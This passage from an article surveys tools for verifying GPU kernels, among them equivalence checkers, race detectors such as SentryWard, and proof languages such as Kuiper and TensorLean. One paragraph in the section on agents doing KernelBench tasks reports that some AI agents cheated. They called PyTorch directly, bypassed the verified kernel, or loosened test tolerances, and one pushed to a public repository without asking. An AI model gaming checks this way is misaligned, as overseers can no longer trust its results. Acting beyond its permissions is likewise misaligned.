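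Checking the first output cell was enough to expose 218 of the 226 wrong results. This supports the hypothesis, but Dirigo is likely to miss bugs that affect only a few cells, and the count leaves out any bugs it missed. Two of the bugs it found affected no more than about 0.3% of the cells. Dirigo found them because it starts with likely trouble spots, such as the cells that the first and last threads write, though one of them still took 1,289 attempts.

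In another 3,341 programs, every cell that Dirigo had time to check was correct. That is good evidence of equivalence, but a proof requires checking all the cells. Dirigo did this for 1,646 programs, and the slowest would take an estimated seven years. Of the remaining programs, 1,175 ran out of time and 1,872 were of a kind that Dirigo doesn't support. Racer's proof reuse addresses the same difficulty by showing that many cells don't need a separate check.

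### Comparing kernels at higher levels

Equivalence checkers can also work on code at a higher level than PTX. In *Tensor Algebra Equivalence Checker*, Taneja, St. John and Serrino (2026) compare PyTorch and Triton programs before the compiler lowers them. They proved 16 optimized KernelBench kernels equivalent to their originals and confirmed two bugs that numerical tests had missed. One was a shortened constant whose effect was about a hundred times smaller than a typical tolerance. So far the tool handles only code without loops, and its proofs assume that the compiler translates the kernel correctly.

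*LARK* (Zhang, Nie et al., 2026) has language models write the equivalence proofs in Lean. Volta and Racer unroll every loop, which turns a long sum into a long formula. LARK instead keeps the loop and proves by induction that each pass computes its part of the result. A language model divides the kernel into segments, and Lean checks that the division hasn't changed the program. Language models then prove that the segments together compute what the PyTorch version does, with Lean checking each step.

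LARK verified nine of ten kernels from vLLM, SGLang and other open-source projects, but Zhang and colleagues had to adapt the kernels first, and the theorems are about the adapted versions. Most of the changes only rearranged the code, though all but one of the ten adapted kernels also differed in meaning from the original, such as by using a 32-bit index in place of a 64-bit one. Each proof took a language model between 63 million and 529 million tokens of input, which is a lot of computation for a check that Racer often completes in seconds. LARK's theorem also doesn't rule out writes beyond the end of an array, which Racer checks for.

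The tenth kernel, a softmax from the llm.c project, had a data race. In its last pass, a thread reads a cell that another thread may be writing at the same time, then discards the value. The output is correct, so no ordinary test would detect the race. Zhang and colleagues call it benign, but LARK rejected the kernel because the tool requires proof that no two threads make conflicting accesses to the same cell between barriers, whether or not they use the values.

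## Proving that threads are correctly synchronized

The race in the llm.c softmax was harmless, but other races can make the output wrong. Tests often miss them because testers choose a kernel's inputs but rarely control its schedule, the order in which the GPU carries out the threads' steps. The schedule may hardly vary on one chip with one workload, so the tests may never run the schedule that causes the error.

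FlashMLA, DeepSeek's library of attention kernels, had a race like this. In one of its kernels for NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, threads 0 and 64 share the work on a row. On each pass through a loop, each thread writes the maximum it has found to a shared buffer, waits at a barrier, and reads the other's maximum. After the loop, the threads use the same buffer to exchange running totals, but no barrier separates the last read of a maximum from the first write of a total. If thread 0 runs ahead, it can overwrite its maximum with its total before thread 64 has read the maximum.

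In *SentryWard*, Wu, Vennam and colleagues (2026) used a verifier to find the missing barrier in the FlashMLA kernel. The kernel had passed all 1,534 test cases on a B200 GPU, but when they delayed the last read, 637 cases gave wrong outputs. Once they added the barrier, all 1,534 passed under the same delay. FlashMLA's developers have since fixed the kernel. Because the delay was artificial, the experiment doesn't show whether or how often the race affected real users.

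### An arbitrary pair of threads

Researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft Research published GPUVerify, an early verifier for GPU races, in 2012. A data race is always a conflict between two threads, so GPUVerify models two threads instead of thousands. It treats their thread numbers, s and t, as unknown and assumes only that they differ.

In the simple softmax kernel, for example, thread s writes cell s and thread t writes cell t, so the two writes never collide. If the programmer forgot the barrier, thread t might read cell s while thread s was writing it, and the tool would report a race. Because s and t stand for any two different threads, the same argument covers all 523,776 pairs in a block of 1,024 threads.

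Like Volta, GPUVerify needs to check only one fixed schedule, as long as barriers are the only way the threads synchronize. It can therefore turn the kernel into an ordinary sequential program and pass that program to existing verification tools. It also checks for barrier divergence, in which some threads of a block reach a barrier and others don't.

*The Design and Implementation of a Verification Technique for GPU Kernels* evaluates GPUVerify on 162 kernels from public and commercial sources, many of which the tool could verify automatically. In his memoir, *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, Donaldson (2026), one of the tool's developers, writes that the benchmarking company Rightware used it on a whole suite of kernels and found a defect.

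GPUVerify can raise false alarms because it has to make cautious assumptions about what other threads have written. For example, one thread might give every other thread a different slot number, and each of them then writes to its own slot. There is no race, but GPUVerify can't rule out that two threads received the same number, so it reports one. Donaldson says such kernels were a minority.

Loops were harder to verify. GPUVerify generates a large set of candidate invariants and discards those it can't prove. If the remaining ones are too weak, it reports a false race that looks just like a real one to the user. The SMT solvers were also unpredictable, and simplifying a program sometimes made it much slower to verify. Donaldson thinks this unpredictability limited the tool more than kernel size did.

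### Integer overflows and array bounds

According to *KernelArmor* (2026), GPUVerify doesn't check by default whether a thread stays within an array. *Model2Kernel* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that looks for out-of-bounds accesses in the kernels that run language models. The tool treats the thread's number as an unknown, so one symbolic run can represent every thread, and it adds a second unknown thread to look for races.

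Model2Kernel first works out which sizes the model fixes and which depend on the users' requests. In one DeepSeek model, each token has 7,168 numbers, which vLLM's normalization kernel handles in 896 groups of eight. To find a token's data, the kernel multiplies the token's position by 896 and stores the result in a signed 32-bit integer. With 19 texts of 128,000 tokens each, the product reaches about 2.18 billion, but the largest signed 32-bit integer is about 2.15 billion. The result wraps around to a negative number, so the kernel accesses memory outside the array.

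On 173 kernels, the tool found 353 previously unknown bugs and raised nine false alarms. Of the bugs, 328 were integer overflows, 25 were out-of-bounds array accesses, and none were data races. The total is somewhat inflated, since 24 of the overflows come from copies of the same code fragment.

Many of the overflows also occur only with enormous inputs. He and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 texts of a million tokens each, to cover models that may appear soon. Few services are likely to process that much text in one launch today, so many of these bugs probably don't cause errors yet. But short tests won't reveal them. When He and colleagues ran the vLLM models on real GPUs with at most 119 tokens, no errors occurred.

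Model2Kernel also found 15 of 20 memory bugs that vLLM's developers had already fixed. Of the 20, users had reported 13 from production, unit tests had caught six, and a code review had caught one. As with Racer's bugs, the record may leave out mistakes that tests caught before release.

The whole analysis took about 986 hours of computing, mostly on vLLM. Each kernel analysis had a one-hour limit, which 778 of the 8,562 analyses reached, so a kernel with no reported bugs may still have some.

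### Barriers that count arrivals and bytes

GPUVerify suits kernels in which all the threads of a block load a tile, wait at a barrier, and then compute. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have separate units for copying tiles and multiplying matrices. These units work asynchronously, so a thread can start a copy and go on to its next instruction before the copy finishes. The thread can therefore race with an operation it started itself.

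The fastest kernels use this through warp specialization, which gives warps different jobs. One warp starts the copies, while another starts multiplications on tiles that have already arrived. The multiplying warp must wait until its tiles are complete, and the loading warp must not overwrite a tile that the tensor cores are still reading.

An ordinary barrier only counts threads, so it can't detect whether a copy has finished. NVIDIA therefore added a type of barrier called an mbarrier, which counts both the arrivals and the bytes still outstanding. When both counts reach zero, the current round ends, the waiting threads continue, and the counts reset for the next round.

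Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a matrix multiplication kernel that loads two tiles of 8,192 numbers each. For simplicity, they count numbers instead of bytes. The barrier's counts of pending arrivals and pending numbers start at (1, 0). The loading thread arrives and registers both copies, which changes the counts to (0, 16,384). Each finished copy subtracts 8,192. After the second, the counts are (0, 0), and the multiplication can start.

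A different mbarrier signals that the multiplication is done. The threads should wait for it before they read the results and write them to global memory. If the programmer leaves out that wait, the output depends on the schedule:

| Step | Multiplication finishes in time | Threads read too early |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A thread starts the multiplication | A thread starts the multiplication |
| 2 | The tensor core writes the results | The threads read memory that doesn't hold the results yet |
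| 3 | The barrier's round ends | The tensor core writes the results |
| 4 | The threads read the correct results | The barrier's round ends |

The barrier works in both columns, but nothing makes the threads wait for it. If the multiplication usually finishes quickly, tests may produce only what the left-hand column shows.

A subtler mistake is to announce the two copies separately. After the loading thread arrives and announces the first copy, the counts are (0, 8,192). If it announces the second copy right away, they rise to (0, 16,384) and the code works. But if the first copy finishes before the second announcement, the counts drop to (0, 0) and the round ends too soon. The multiplication can then start without its second tile, so the code fails on some schedules even though every wait is in place.

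### One ordering for every schedule

SentryWard, the verifier that found the FlashMLA race, works on PTX code with fixed array sizes and launch settings. It first simulates one complete run and records which round each barrier update and wait belongs to. It then tries to prove that every other run would produce the same record.

To do this, it draws a graph with arrows from each event to the events that must come after it. In the matrix multiplication example, arrows lead from the announcement and the two finished copies to the end of the round, and from there to the start of the multiplication. SentryWard then checks four conditions on the graph:

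- Every update in one round of a barrier comes before every update in the next.
- The kernel sets up a barrier before using it.
- Each wait can refer to only one round. (The usual kind of wait identifies its round only as odd or even, so a badly timed one might be ambiguous.)
- The counts can't both reach zero before all of the round's updates have happened.

The separate announcements fail the last condition. The first announcement and the first finished copy can both happen before anything else in the round, and together they bring the counts to (0, 0). A round with many updates has exponentially many such combinations, but SentryWard can find the most dangerous one with minimum cut, a standard graph algorithm.

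Wu and colleagues proved that a kernel whose simulated run completes without an error meets these conditions exactly when all its runs assign updates and waits to the same rounds. They built on WEFT, a 2015 verifier for an older type of barrier. That barrier's count only goes down during a round, so WEFT didn't need the last condition.

Once the graph has passed, it is valid for every schedule. Two conflicting accesses are safe if a path in the graph leads from one to the other, so SentryWard looks for pairs with no such path. Without the wait in the matrix multiplication kernel, no path leads from the tensor core's write to the threads' reads, so SentryWard reports the race even if its simulation followed the harmless schedule.

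SentryWard checks resource lifetimes in much the same way. Blackwell GPUs keep the results of matrix multiplications in a special tensor memory, which kernels allocate and release themselves. Every access must come after the allocation and before the release. If a kernel passes this check too, each read gets the same value on every schedule, so SentryWard can derive a formula for each output and compare it with a reference written in PyTorch.

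A successful proof covers all schedules and all permitted input values, but only for one set of array sizes and launch settings. SentryWard doesn't handle branches that depend on the data. It also assumes that each write is immediately visible to all threads, which real GPUs don't guarantee.

### Results from 12 libraries

Wu and colleagues ran SentryWard on 189 kernel configurations from 12 GPU libraries and compilers, including PyTorch, vLLM, Triton and NVIDIA's CUTLASS.

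| Result | Configurations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 105 | 55.6% |
| Flagged for a possible error | 64 | 33.9% |
| Unsupported, because of dynamic control flow | 17 | 9.0% |
| Not proved equivalent to the reference | 2 | 1.1% |
| Analysis budget exhausted | 1 | 0.5% |

The successful proofs took a median of 14.9 seconds. Larger outputs often add little time because SentryWard can group threads that do the same thing. For matrix multiplication and softmax, making the output eight times as wide changed the proof time by less than 10%.

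Of the 64 flagged configurations, 33 have a possible lifetime error, 18 a possible race, eight a problem with barrier rounds, and five undefined behavior. They represent fewer than 64 separate bugs. Ten, for example, are variants of FlashAttention's forward kernel with the same problem. In 22 of the lifetime cases, SentryWard only failed to prove that an access finishes before the kernel releases the memory.

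Many of the reports were nevertheless useful. Developers of CUTLASS, FlashInfer, vLLM and FlashMLA confirmed and fixed problems that SentryWard found. It also flagged a race in PyTorch 2.8 that PyTorch's developers had independently fixed in version 2.9. The two configurations that it couldn't prove equivalent turned out to be wrong on some permitted inputs.

It's debatable whether one of the CUTLASS reports describes a bug. In an attention kernel for Blackwell, each thread starts to read a result from tensor memory and then, without waiting for the read to finish, signals that the memory can be released. The kernel might therefore release the memory too early. Wu and colleagues fixed this by adding a wait instruction, but the compiler in CUDA 13.2 already inserted that wait, so their fix didn't change the generated code.

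Someone running that compiled kernel has no bug, since the wait is there, but it makes sense for the maintainers of the source code to call it a bug because the next compiler doesn't have to insert the wait. NVIDIA's old summation kernels, which Volta rejected, similarly became unsafe when NVIDIA dropped a guarantee they relied on. The number of flagged configurations shouldn't be read as the number of kernels that give wrong answers today.

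A report about FlashInfer is similar. The threads of a warp pass numbers to one another with a shuffle instruction, and then all write the total to a cell that thread 0 had read earlier. In practice the shuffle probably keeps these accesses in order, because thread 0 can't pass on a number it hasn't read. But PTX doesn't guarantee that a shuffle orders memory accesses. FlashInfer's developers confirmed the problem and fixed it by letting only one thread write the total.

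### Removing unnecessary synchronization

A verifier can also show that a barrier isn't needed. Wu and colleagues took 95 kernels that had passed the synchronization, race and lifetime checks and tried deleting their barriers, waits and similar instructions one at a time. They kept each deletion if the kernel still passed.

They could remove synchronization from 83 of the 95 kernels, which eliminated 37.7% of the synchronization points executed across all 95. The median reduction in run time for those 83 kernels was only 1.0% on a B200, and the largest was 15%.

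A median gain of 1% wouldn't persuade many programmers to adopt a verifier, although it could be worthwhile for a kernel that runs on thousands of GPUs. The deletions are also known to be safe only for the configuration that SentryWard checked. Wu and colleagues chose array sizes that use the kernels' general code paths to reduce the chance that another size would need a deleted barrier. A careful user would still rerun the checks for each new size.

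### Finding races with delays

The delay that exposed the FlashMLA race suggests another approach, varying the schedule during tests. *RESOLVE* (Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this automatically. It runs a kernel several times on the same input, delays some of the memory accesses, and compares the contents of memory bit for bit. Any difference means the result depends on the schedule, so the comparison needs no tolerance. The tool also needs no source code, because it works on compiled NVIDIA programs, whatever language the programmer used.

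Testing with random delays would take hours, so RESOLVE first traces the kernel's memory accesses to see where threads might conflict. It found no possible conflict in 41 of 100 kernels written by a language model, so it could skip the delays for those. The median test took 88 seconds.

Vedadi Gargary and colleagues tested this by having an AI agent damage the synchronization in the kernels, for instance by deleting a barrier. RESOLVE caught 92 of the 143 faulty versions. Of the 51 it missed, three had the fault in code that never runs, and 28 had a race that never changed the final value. In the other 20, the conflict was between threads of the same warp, and RESOLVE's delays can't separate those threads.

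Of the 92, 90 gave different results on repeated runs without any delays. Running a kernel several times and comparing the outputs bit for bit may therefore catch many careless mistakes. Races in released software are probably harder to find, since the obvious ones are more likely to have shown up already.

RESOLVE also found four problems in three mega-kernels, which combine many steps of a model into one kernel. Three of the problems appeared consistently only with delays. Two of the four problems were clear bugs in LUCE, which runs all the layers of a small language model in a single launch. In one, a thread block resets a barrier's counters while other blocks may already be arriving at it. In the other, several blocks use the same scratch memory.

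The other two problems affect FlashMoE and FastMoE, which assign tokens to a model's "experts". When an expert is full, the kernels drop some tokens, and which ones they drop depends on which thread blocks arrive first. Whether this is a bug is under discussion. AI agents repaired all four problems. Three of the repairs changed the speed by less than 2%, but the fourth made FastMoE 10.5% slower.

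RESOLVE also tries to show that a kernel computes the right function. An agent rewrites the kernel and its reference as simpler programs with as little parallelism as possible. The simpler programs must produce the same outputs as the originals, bit for bit, in tests. Agents then translate the simpler programs into a language called Kuiper and prove that they compute the same formula in exact arithmetic.

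Of the 100 kernels, 15 matched their references bit for bit and needed no proof. Two did no computation, although they had passed KernelBench's tests. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues put 14 of the others through the whole process and obtained proofs for 11. The median time was about 2 hours and 23 minutes per kernel. Only tests connect the original kernels to the rewritten ones, so the result is strong evidence about the originals but not a proof.

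### Synchronization as annotations

*Exo-GPU* (Akeley, Ikarashi and Ragan-Kelley, 2026) starts with the programming language instead of a finished kernel. A kernel in this language is an ordinary sequential program with annotations that assign loops to threads and say where the threads should synchronize. Without the annotations, the program defines what the kernel should compute, so the checker only has to show that running the kernel in parallel doesn't change the result.

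The checker runs the program on an imaginary machine. Instead of a number, each memory cell holds a record of what has accessed it and which threads can rely on those accesses having finished. Synchronization updates the records. If a thread reads a cell before it can rely on the latest write having finished, the checker reports an error. The records also cover asynchronous operations, so the checker can catch a thread that uses the result of its own matrix multiplication too early.

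Annotated code can still be fast. Matrix multiplication kernels written in Exo-GPU reached more than 80% of an H100's theoretical peak speed on large matrices, and some were faster than NVIDIA's own library. Checking the synchronization took 2 seconds for matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, 16 seconds for 2,048, and 128 seconds for 4,096. Each doubling multiplies the number of memory operations by eight, so the check takes eight times as long. Akeley and colleagues suggest using small matrices during development and checking the real size at the end.

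Like SentryWard, Exo-GPU checks one set of sizes at a time, and it doesn't yet support Blackwell's tensor cores. Its fastest kernels also needed two rewriting steps that the checker couldn't confirm. Akeley and colleagues marked both steps as unsafe in the code but argue that they are correct.

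## Kernels written together with their proofs

A tool that checks a finished kernel has to find its own proof that the kernel is correct. Racer, for instance, unrolls every loop and compares the resulting formulas, so it has to repeat the check for each array size. But whoever wrote the kernel usually had a reason to expect its loops to give the right result. If the author writes that reason down in a form that a computer can check, the tool doesn't have to find it, and one proof can cover every size, but the author, who may be a person or a language model, has much more to write.

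### Preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants

For matrix multiplication, the author has to add only a few notes. Here is the work of the thread responsible for row i and column j of C, in simplified notation:

```
requires: permission to read A and B
          permission to write C[i,j]
ensures:  C[i,j] = A[i,0]*B[0,j] + ... + A[i,n-1]*B[n-1,j]

sum = 0
k = 0
while k < n:
    invariant: k <= n, and sum is the total of the first k products
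    sum = sum + A[i,k] * B[k,j]
    k = k + 1
C[i,j] = sum
```

The `requires` lines are the precondition, which must hold when the code starts. The `ensures` line is the postcondition, which the code guarantees at the end if the precondition held at the start. The loop invariant connects the two.

Before the first pass, k and sum are both zero, and the total of no products is zero, so the invariant holds. Each pass adds the next product and increases k by one, so the invariant still holds afterward. When the loop ends, k equals n, so sum is the total of all n products, as the postcondition requires. This short proof doesn't assume a particular n, so it covers matrices of every size.

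Suppose the programmer had written `k < n - 1` by mistake. The invariant would still hold on every pass, but the loop would end with one product missing. The postcondition wouldn't follow, so the verifier would reject the kernel.

### Permission to read and write memory

The precondition also mentions permissions, an idea from separation logic. John Reynolds developed this logic for programs that use pointers, and Peter O'Hearn later noticed that it also suits programs that run in parallel. A statement such as

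$$x \mapsto 5 \;*\; y \mapsto 10$$

means that the current thread owns a memory cell x containing 5 and a separate cell y containing 10. The star guarantees that the cells are different. No other thread can touch them, so nothing another thread does can spoil a proof about them.

If one thread turns a state P₁ into Q₁, and another turns P₂ into Q₂, then running them together turns P₁ ∗ P₂ into Q₁ ∗ Q₂. The proof doesn't have to cover the different orders in which their steps could run.

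Threads often need to read the same data, so the logic lets them split a permission into fractions. Any fraction is enough to read a cell, but writing to it requires the whole permission. A million threads can each hold a millionth of the permission for matrix A and read A. None can write to A until it has collected all the others' shares, so a data race can't occur.

If the programmer leaves the `if` line out of the earlier matrix multiplication kernel, a surplus thread would write to a cell that belongs to another thread. The surplus thread can't get permission for that cell, so the proof fails.

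Barriers let threads exchange permissions. In a tiled kernel, each thread starts with permission to write one cell of the shared tile. At the barrier, it gives up that permission and receives a share of the permission for every cell, which lets it read what the other threads have copied. The programmer must prove that the permissions the threads give up cover the ones they receive. If the programmer forgets the barrier, the thread never gets permission to read its neighbors' cells, and the verifier rejects the kernel without simulating any thread schedules.

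### Kuiper: from one thread to the whole kernel

Researchers at Microsoft Research, TU Berlin and ETH Zurich built a GPU language on these ideas and presented it at the programming languages conference PLDI in June 2026. *Kuiper* (Martínez, Köpcke and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a library inside F\*, a language for writing programs and proofs together, which RESOLVE's agents also used for their proofs. A Kuiper kernel looks much like CUDA with a precondition, a postcondition and invariants added. The F\* verifier passes many of the smaller proof steps to an SMT solver, and the programmer supplies the rest.

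To extend a proof about one thread to the whole matrix product, the programmer adds two steps around the kernel launch. Before the launch, the program owns all of A, B and C. The setup step splits that ownership into one package per thread, each with a share of A and B and one cell of C. After the launch, the teardown step puts the packages back together. Every cell of C now contains the right sum, so C as a whole contains A × B. The proof about one thread holds whatever the thread's number, so Kuiper needs only one such proof, however many threads the kernel launches.

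The main processor launches the kernel but can't read the arrays in GPU memory that the kernel works on, so Martínez and colleagues attach a location to each permission. The main processor can then hold a guarantee that an array in GPU memory contains certain values, even though it can't read the array. Similarly, threads in one block can pass a piece of shared memory among themselves but not to another block.

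The programmer can also leave many details open, such as the number type, the tile sizes, and whether a matrix is stored in memory row by row or column by column. One proof then covers every permitted combination. This is useful because programmers normally find the fastest settings by trying hundreds. Martínez and colleagues tried 716 settings for one matrix multiplication kernel, and the best was almost twice as fast as the median. They didn't have to worry that an unusual tile size would break the kernel, because the proof covered it.

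Once the verifier accepts a kernel, Kuiper discards the proof and translates the rest into ordinary CUDA for NVIDIA's compiler. The Kuiper source is much longer than the CUDA it produces. A plain matrix multiplication takes 393 lines in Kuiper and becomes 41 lines of CUDA, while a fast version for tensor cores takes 2,738 lines and becomes 137. Softmax takes 224 lines and becomes 68. These kernels also rely on nearly 23,000 lines of shared libraries and framework code, which other kernels can reuse.

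### Speed against NVIDIA's library

Martínez and colleagues compared two Kuiper matrix multiplication kernels with cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library, on 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. Without tensor cores, Kuiper reached between 86% and 111% of cuBLAS's speed on three GPUs. With tensor cores, it reached 87% on an RTX 3050, a consumer GPU, and 78% on an A6000, but only 40% on an A100, a data center GPU.

The slowdown on the A100 would matter a lot to anyone who trains models, but the proof doesn't cause it. Martínez and colleagues also wrote the same algorithm by hand in CUDA, and it was about as slow. The A100 can copy tiles into shared memory while it computes, and Kuiper doesn't support these asynchronous copies yet. The newer GPUs in the previous examples rely on asynchronous operations even more, so a verified language has to keep adding support for new hardware features to stay fast.

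Kuiper proves "partial correctness", meaning that if the kernel finishes, its result is right. This doesn't rule out a deadlock, in which threads wait for one another forever. A deadlock is less serious than a wrong result, since people usually notice when a kernel never finishes.

### What "approximately correct" means

Rounding creates a problem for postconditions. If a specification requires the floating-point sum that comes from adding numbers left to right, a kernel that adds them in pairs will fail, even though programmers consider both correct. Kuiper's answer is a relation, written ≈, between computed numbers and ideal real numbers. It comes with rules such as

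$$x \approx a \;\text{ and }\; y \approx b \;\Rightarrow\; x + y \approx a + b,$$

where the sum on the left includes rounding and the one on the right doesn't. Multiplication has a similar rule.

These rules put no limit on the error. Martínez and colleagues point out that they would hold even if every floating-point number counted as approximating every real number. The guarantee comes from restricting proofs to these rules. An output can be proved to approximate a sum of 64 products only if the kernel's operations would give exactly that sum without rounding, so there is no such proof for a kernel that adds only 32 of them.

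The same generic code also runs on integers, where ≈ means equality except for wraparound. A wrong index or skipped term would therefore make the integer version incorrect, and the verifier would reject it.

### Agents on the 100 KernelBench tasks

Martínez and Sorensen, whose faulty softmax kernels passed KernelBench's tests, wanted to know whether language models could write verified kernels. They gave agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 all 100 tasks in KernelBench's Level 1, each a single operation such as a convolution or a normalization. The agents produced a Kuiper solution for every task, and all of the solutions also passed KernelBench's tests.

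The agents first wrote a kernel and tested it, because tests take little effort and quickly expose a wrong algorithm. They then wrote the specification, the invariants and the rest of the proof. When the verifier rejected a proof, its error message identified the step that had failed, which gave the agent more information than a test's report of a wrong answer.

Most of the solutions are short because they share verified parts. Mean squared error, for example, measures how far a model's predictions are from their targets. The solution subtracts each target from its prediction and squares the result, then sums the squares and divides by their number. Agents had already verified general routines for the first step and the sum, so the new proof only had to connect them. Three other loss functions then took about 60 lines each. Once the shared parts existed, a typical task took 60 to 150 lines.

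The postcondition for mean squared error also shows that the kernel overwrites the predictions, which PyTorch's version leaves unchanged. A caller who still needs them has to copy them first. An ordinary test might not reveal the overwriting, but a person can find it by reading a few lines of the specification.

People still did a good deal of the work. One of the two researchers acted as architect, helped design the shared routines, and reviewed every solution before accepting it. Early on, some agents cheated by submitting Python code that called PyTorch's version, CUDA code that bypassed the verified kernel, or their own test program with a looser tolerance. One pushed a branch to a public repository without asking. Martínez and Sorensen had to ban this behavior explicitly, and sometimes used another agent to look for suspicious solutions.

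F\* also lets a programmer write `admit()` to skip a proof, so every solution had to pass a text search for this and similar commands. The work as a whole still lacks a few proofs about which parts of memory a thread can access, which Martínez and Sorensen judged too tedious to write by hand. The agents' success on all 100 tasks is impressive, but some of the guarantees still depend on these unproved steps.

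Martínez and Sorensen count 14 solutions as exact, meaning that the output must match the specification to the last bit, and 86 as approximate. But in their list of individual tasks, they mark 22 as exact. The difference may come from activation functions such as sigmoid and GELU, which need an exponential or a similar function. Eight of the 22 are of this kind. The other 14 include ReLU, the largest value in a row, and multiplication of a matrix by a single number. Every task that adds up many numbers is approximate, including all the matrix multiplications and convolutions.

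The textbook kernel had failed KernelBench's test on matrix-vector multiplication, but the agent passed it by switching to Kahan summation. The approximate specification stayed the same because both kernels compute the right formula. The proof therefore couldn't show which one was accurate, so Martínez and Sorensen still needed the test.

The kernels are not yet competitive with hand-tuned CUDA in speed. The human reviewer ruled out obvious inefficiencies, but correctness took priority. Merging the separate launches that many solutions use could make them faster.

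An agent can also write a kernel in an ordinary language and have it verified before anyone uses it. Zhang and colleagues connected LARK to a simple kernel-writing agent and tested it on tasks from the KernelCraft benchmark. With GLM 5.3, it produced fully verified kernels for 10 of 12 basic tasks. With Claude Opus 5.5, it did so for all five tasks that merge several operations.

### ProofWright: adding proofs to existing CUDA

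Kuiper doesn't help with an existing CUDA kernel unless someone rewrites it. *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at Georgia Tech and NVIDIA, uses language models to annotate the CUDA code with preconditions, permissions and invariants. VerCors, a verifier based on separation logic, reads these annotations from special comments. The comments don't change what the kernel does, so a wrong one may make the proof fail but can't introduce a bug.

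Language models were bad at writing these comments at first, because there is little VerCors code to learn from. Chatterjee and colleagues gave the agent about 12,000 words of documentation, examples and corrected mistakes. The agent then wrote its own guide from experience. It learned, for instance, to treat convolutions differently from kernels that handle each number separately, because threads share memory differently in the two kinds of kernel.

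Chatterjee and colleagues tried ProofWright on CUDA kernels that a language model had written for KernelBench's Level 1 tasks. It proved that 74% of them access only valid memory and have no data races. This took about three minutes per kernel on average. The other 26% may still be safe, because VerCors sometimes can't find a proof for a correct program.

The agent also chooses the preconditions, and the proof applies only to launches that meet them. The agent often requires a specific number of threads per block, such as 256, to make the proof easier. It could even write a precondition that no launch can satisfy, which would make any claim about the kernel provable. Chatterjee and colleagues ran basic checks for such preconditions but didn't confirm that the preconditions were as permissive as possible.

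An example from Chatterjee and colleagues shows how much can depend on a precondition. GPT-4.1 wrote a sigmoid kernel in which each thread handles four numbers. If the length isn't a multiple of four, the first thread of each block tries to process the one to three numbers left over. They report that threads from different blocks can then write to the same cell, which neither repeated tests nor compute-sanitizer caught.

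In the printed code, though, the starting points of consecutive blocks are separated by the number of threads in a block. With 256 threads per block, the second block would start 256 places after the first, well past the end of the array, so it would write nothing. The race occurs only if a block has one or two threads, and even then the colliding threads write the same value. A verifier should reject the kernel if any block size is allowed, but a precondition requiring at least three threads per block would remove the race, and few programmers would launch this kernel with fewer.

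To show that a kernel also computes the right function, ProofWright first translates the PyTorch program into Rocq without using a language model. An agent then writes a Rocq version of the CUDA kernel and proves the two equal. For ReLU, it proved that replacing negative numbers with zero gives the same result as

$$\frac{x + |x|}{2}.$$

For x = −3 this is (−3 + 3)/2 = 0, and for x = 3 it is 6/2 = 3.

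The agent's Rocq version might not match the real kernel. To test for this, the agent translates the formula into comments for VerCors, which checks the CUDA code against them. A person still had to confirm that the translation was faithful. ProofWright proved equivalence for only 14% of the Level 1 kernels, all of them element-wise, meaning that each output depends only on the inputs at the same position. It could not do so for matrix multiplication.

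### TensorLean and other proofs about PTX

TensorLean, from Columbia University and the security company CertiK, handles much more complicated kernels. *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean* (Sutter, 2026) reports that its developers checked 149 kernel instances from unmodified source code, including every kernel of FlashAttention-2, FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4. They proved 83 correct, and the other 66 led them to 38 bugs.

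The user writes a specification in Lean, using PyTorch's names for the operations. It gives the formula, how the arrays are laid out in memory, which of them the kernel may change, how much error is allowed, and what the kernel can assume about its inputs. TensorLean then tries to prove that the compiled PTX has no data races, always finishes, gives outputs within the tolerance, and does not change any other memory. To handle rounding, it first proves that the formula is right in exact arithmetic and then bounds the rounding error. This guarantee is stronger than Kuiper's ≈, which does not bound the error.

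TensorLean also finds many loop invariants automatically. For a loop that builds up a total, such as the one in online softmax, it looks for a formula for the total after any number of passes and checks it with an SMT solver. If that isn't enough, the developer can add an assertion to the source code as a hint, which TensorLean proves before using. The specifications total 10,278 lines for 151,285 lines of kernel source, or about one line for every 15.

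| Project | Bugs |
|---|---|
| FlashAttention | 23 |
| Liger Kernel | 7 |
| TileOPs | 3 |
| TileLang | 2 |
| DeepGEMM | 2 |
| Triton | 1 |

Of the 102 FlashAttention instances, 56 passed and 46 failed. The failures come from 23 bugs, since the same mistake often affects several instances, and some bugs may matter only for unusual inputs or on future hardware. The failure rate therefore doesn't mean that almost half of FlashAttention gives wrong answers. Of all 38 bugs, half involve improper memory access and 13 are numerical. Seven are data races, including one in FlashAttention-4 that never appeared in 17,760 test runs. TensorLean's developers have reported all 38 to the projects concerned.

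Proofs at this level can be much longer when people and language models have to write them directly. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (Koska, Koska and Koska, 2026) builds a detailed model of PTX and uses it to verify several small kernels with the help of language models. The kernels total 454 instructions and their proofs total 34,034 lines, or about 75 lines per instruction. The ratio is more than twice as high for a matrix multiplication kernel that uses the asynchronous features of NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs.

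The proofs hold for every array size that meets the preconditions, and the method can handle kernels whose next step depends on the data. One example is a small mixture-of-experts layer, a kind of program that Volta rejects. The layer chooses between two experts for each token. It has 120 instructions over three launches, and its proof is 5,722 lines long. But Koska and colleagues wrote all of the PTX by hand. Compilers rearrange code in ways that would make the proofs harder, so the method isn't ready for a library such as FlashAttention.

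### Rust kernels with safety proofs only

Other developers have decided to prove less. NVIDIA's cuda-oxide project lets programmers write GPU kernels in Rust, a language whose compiler already rules out many memory errors. But the compiler checks a kernel as if only one thread were running it, so it can miss mistakes that involve several threads. *Provably Safe and Fast GPU Kernels in Rust* (Pasham, 2026) previews a feature that uses Lean proofs during compilation to fill this gap.

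The programmer marks a kernel for verification and names the properties to prove. There are three:

- No thread reads or writes outside an array. With four threads and an array of three numbers, for example, the fourth thread must stay idle.
- No two threads conflict over the same cell of shared memory between barriers.
- Every thread in a block reaches each barrier. If one thread returns early, the others may wait for it forever.

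Ordinary Rust code checks array bounds while it runs, which slows down inner loops. The compiler can leave those checks out when a proof shows they are unnecessary. Pasham reports 2.118 quadrillion operations per second on a B200, so a safe kernel can still be fast.

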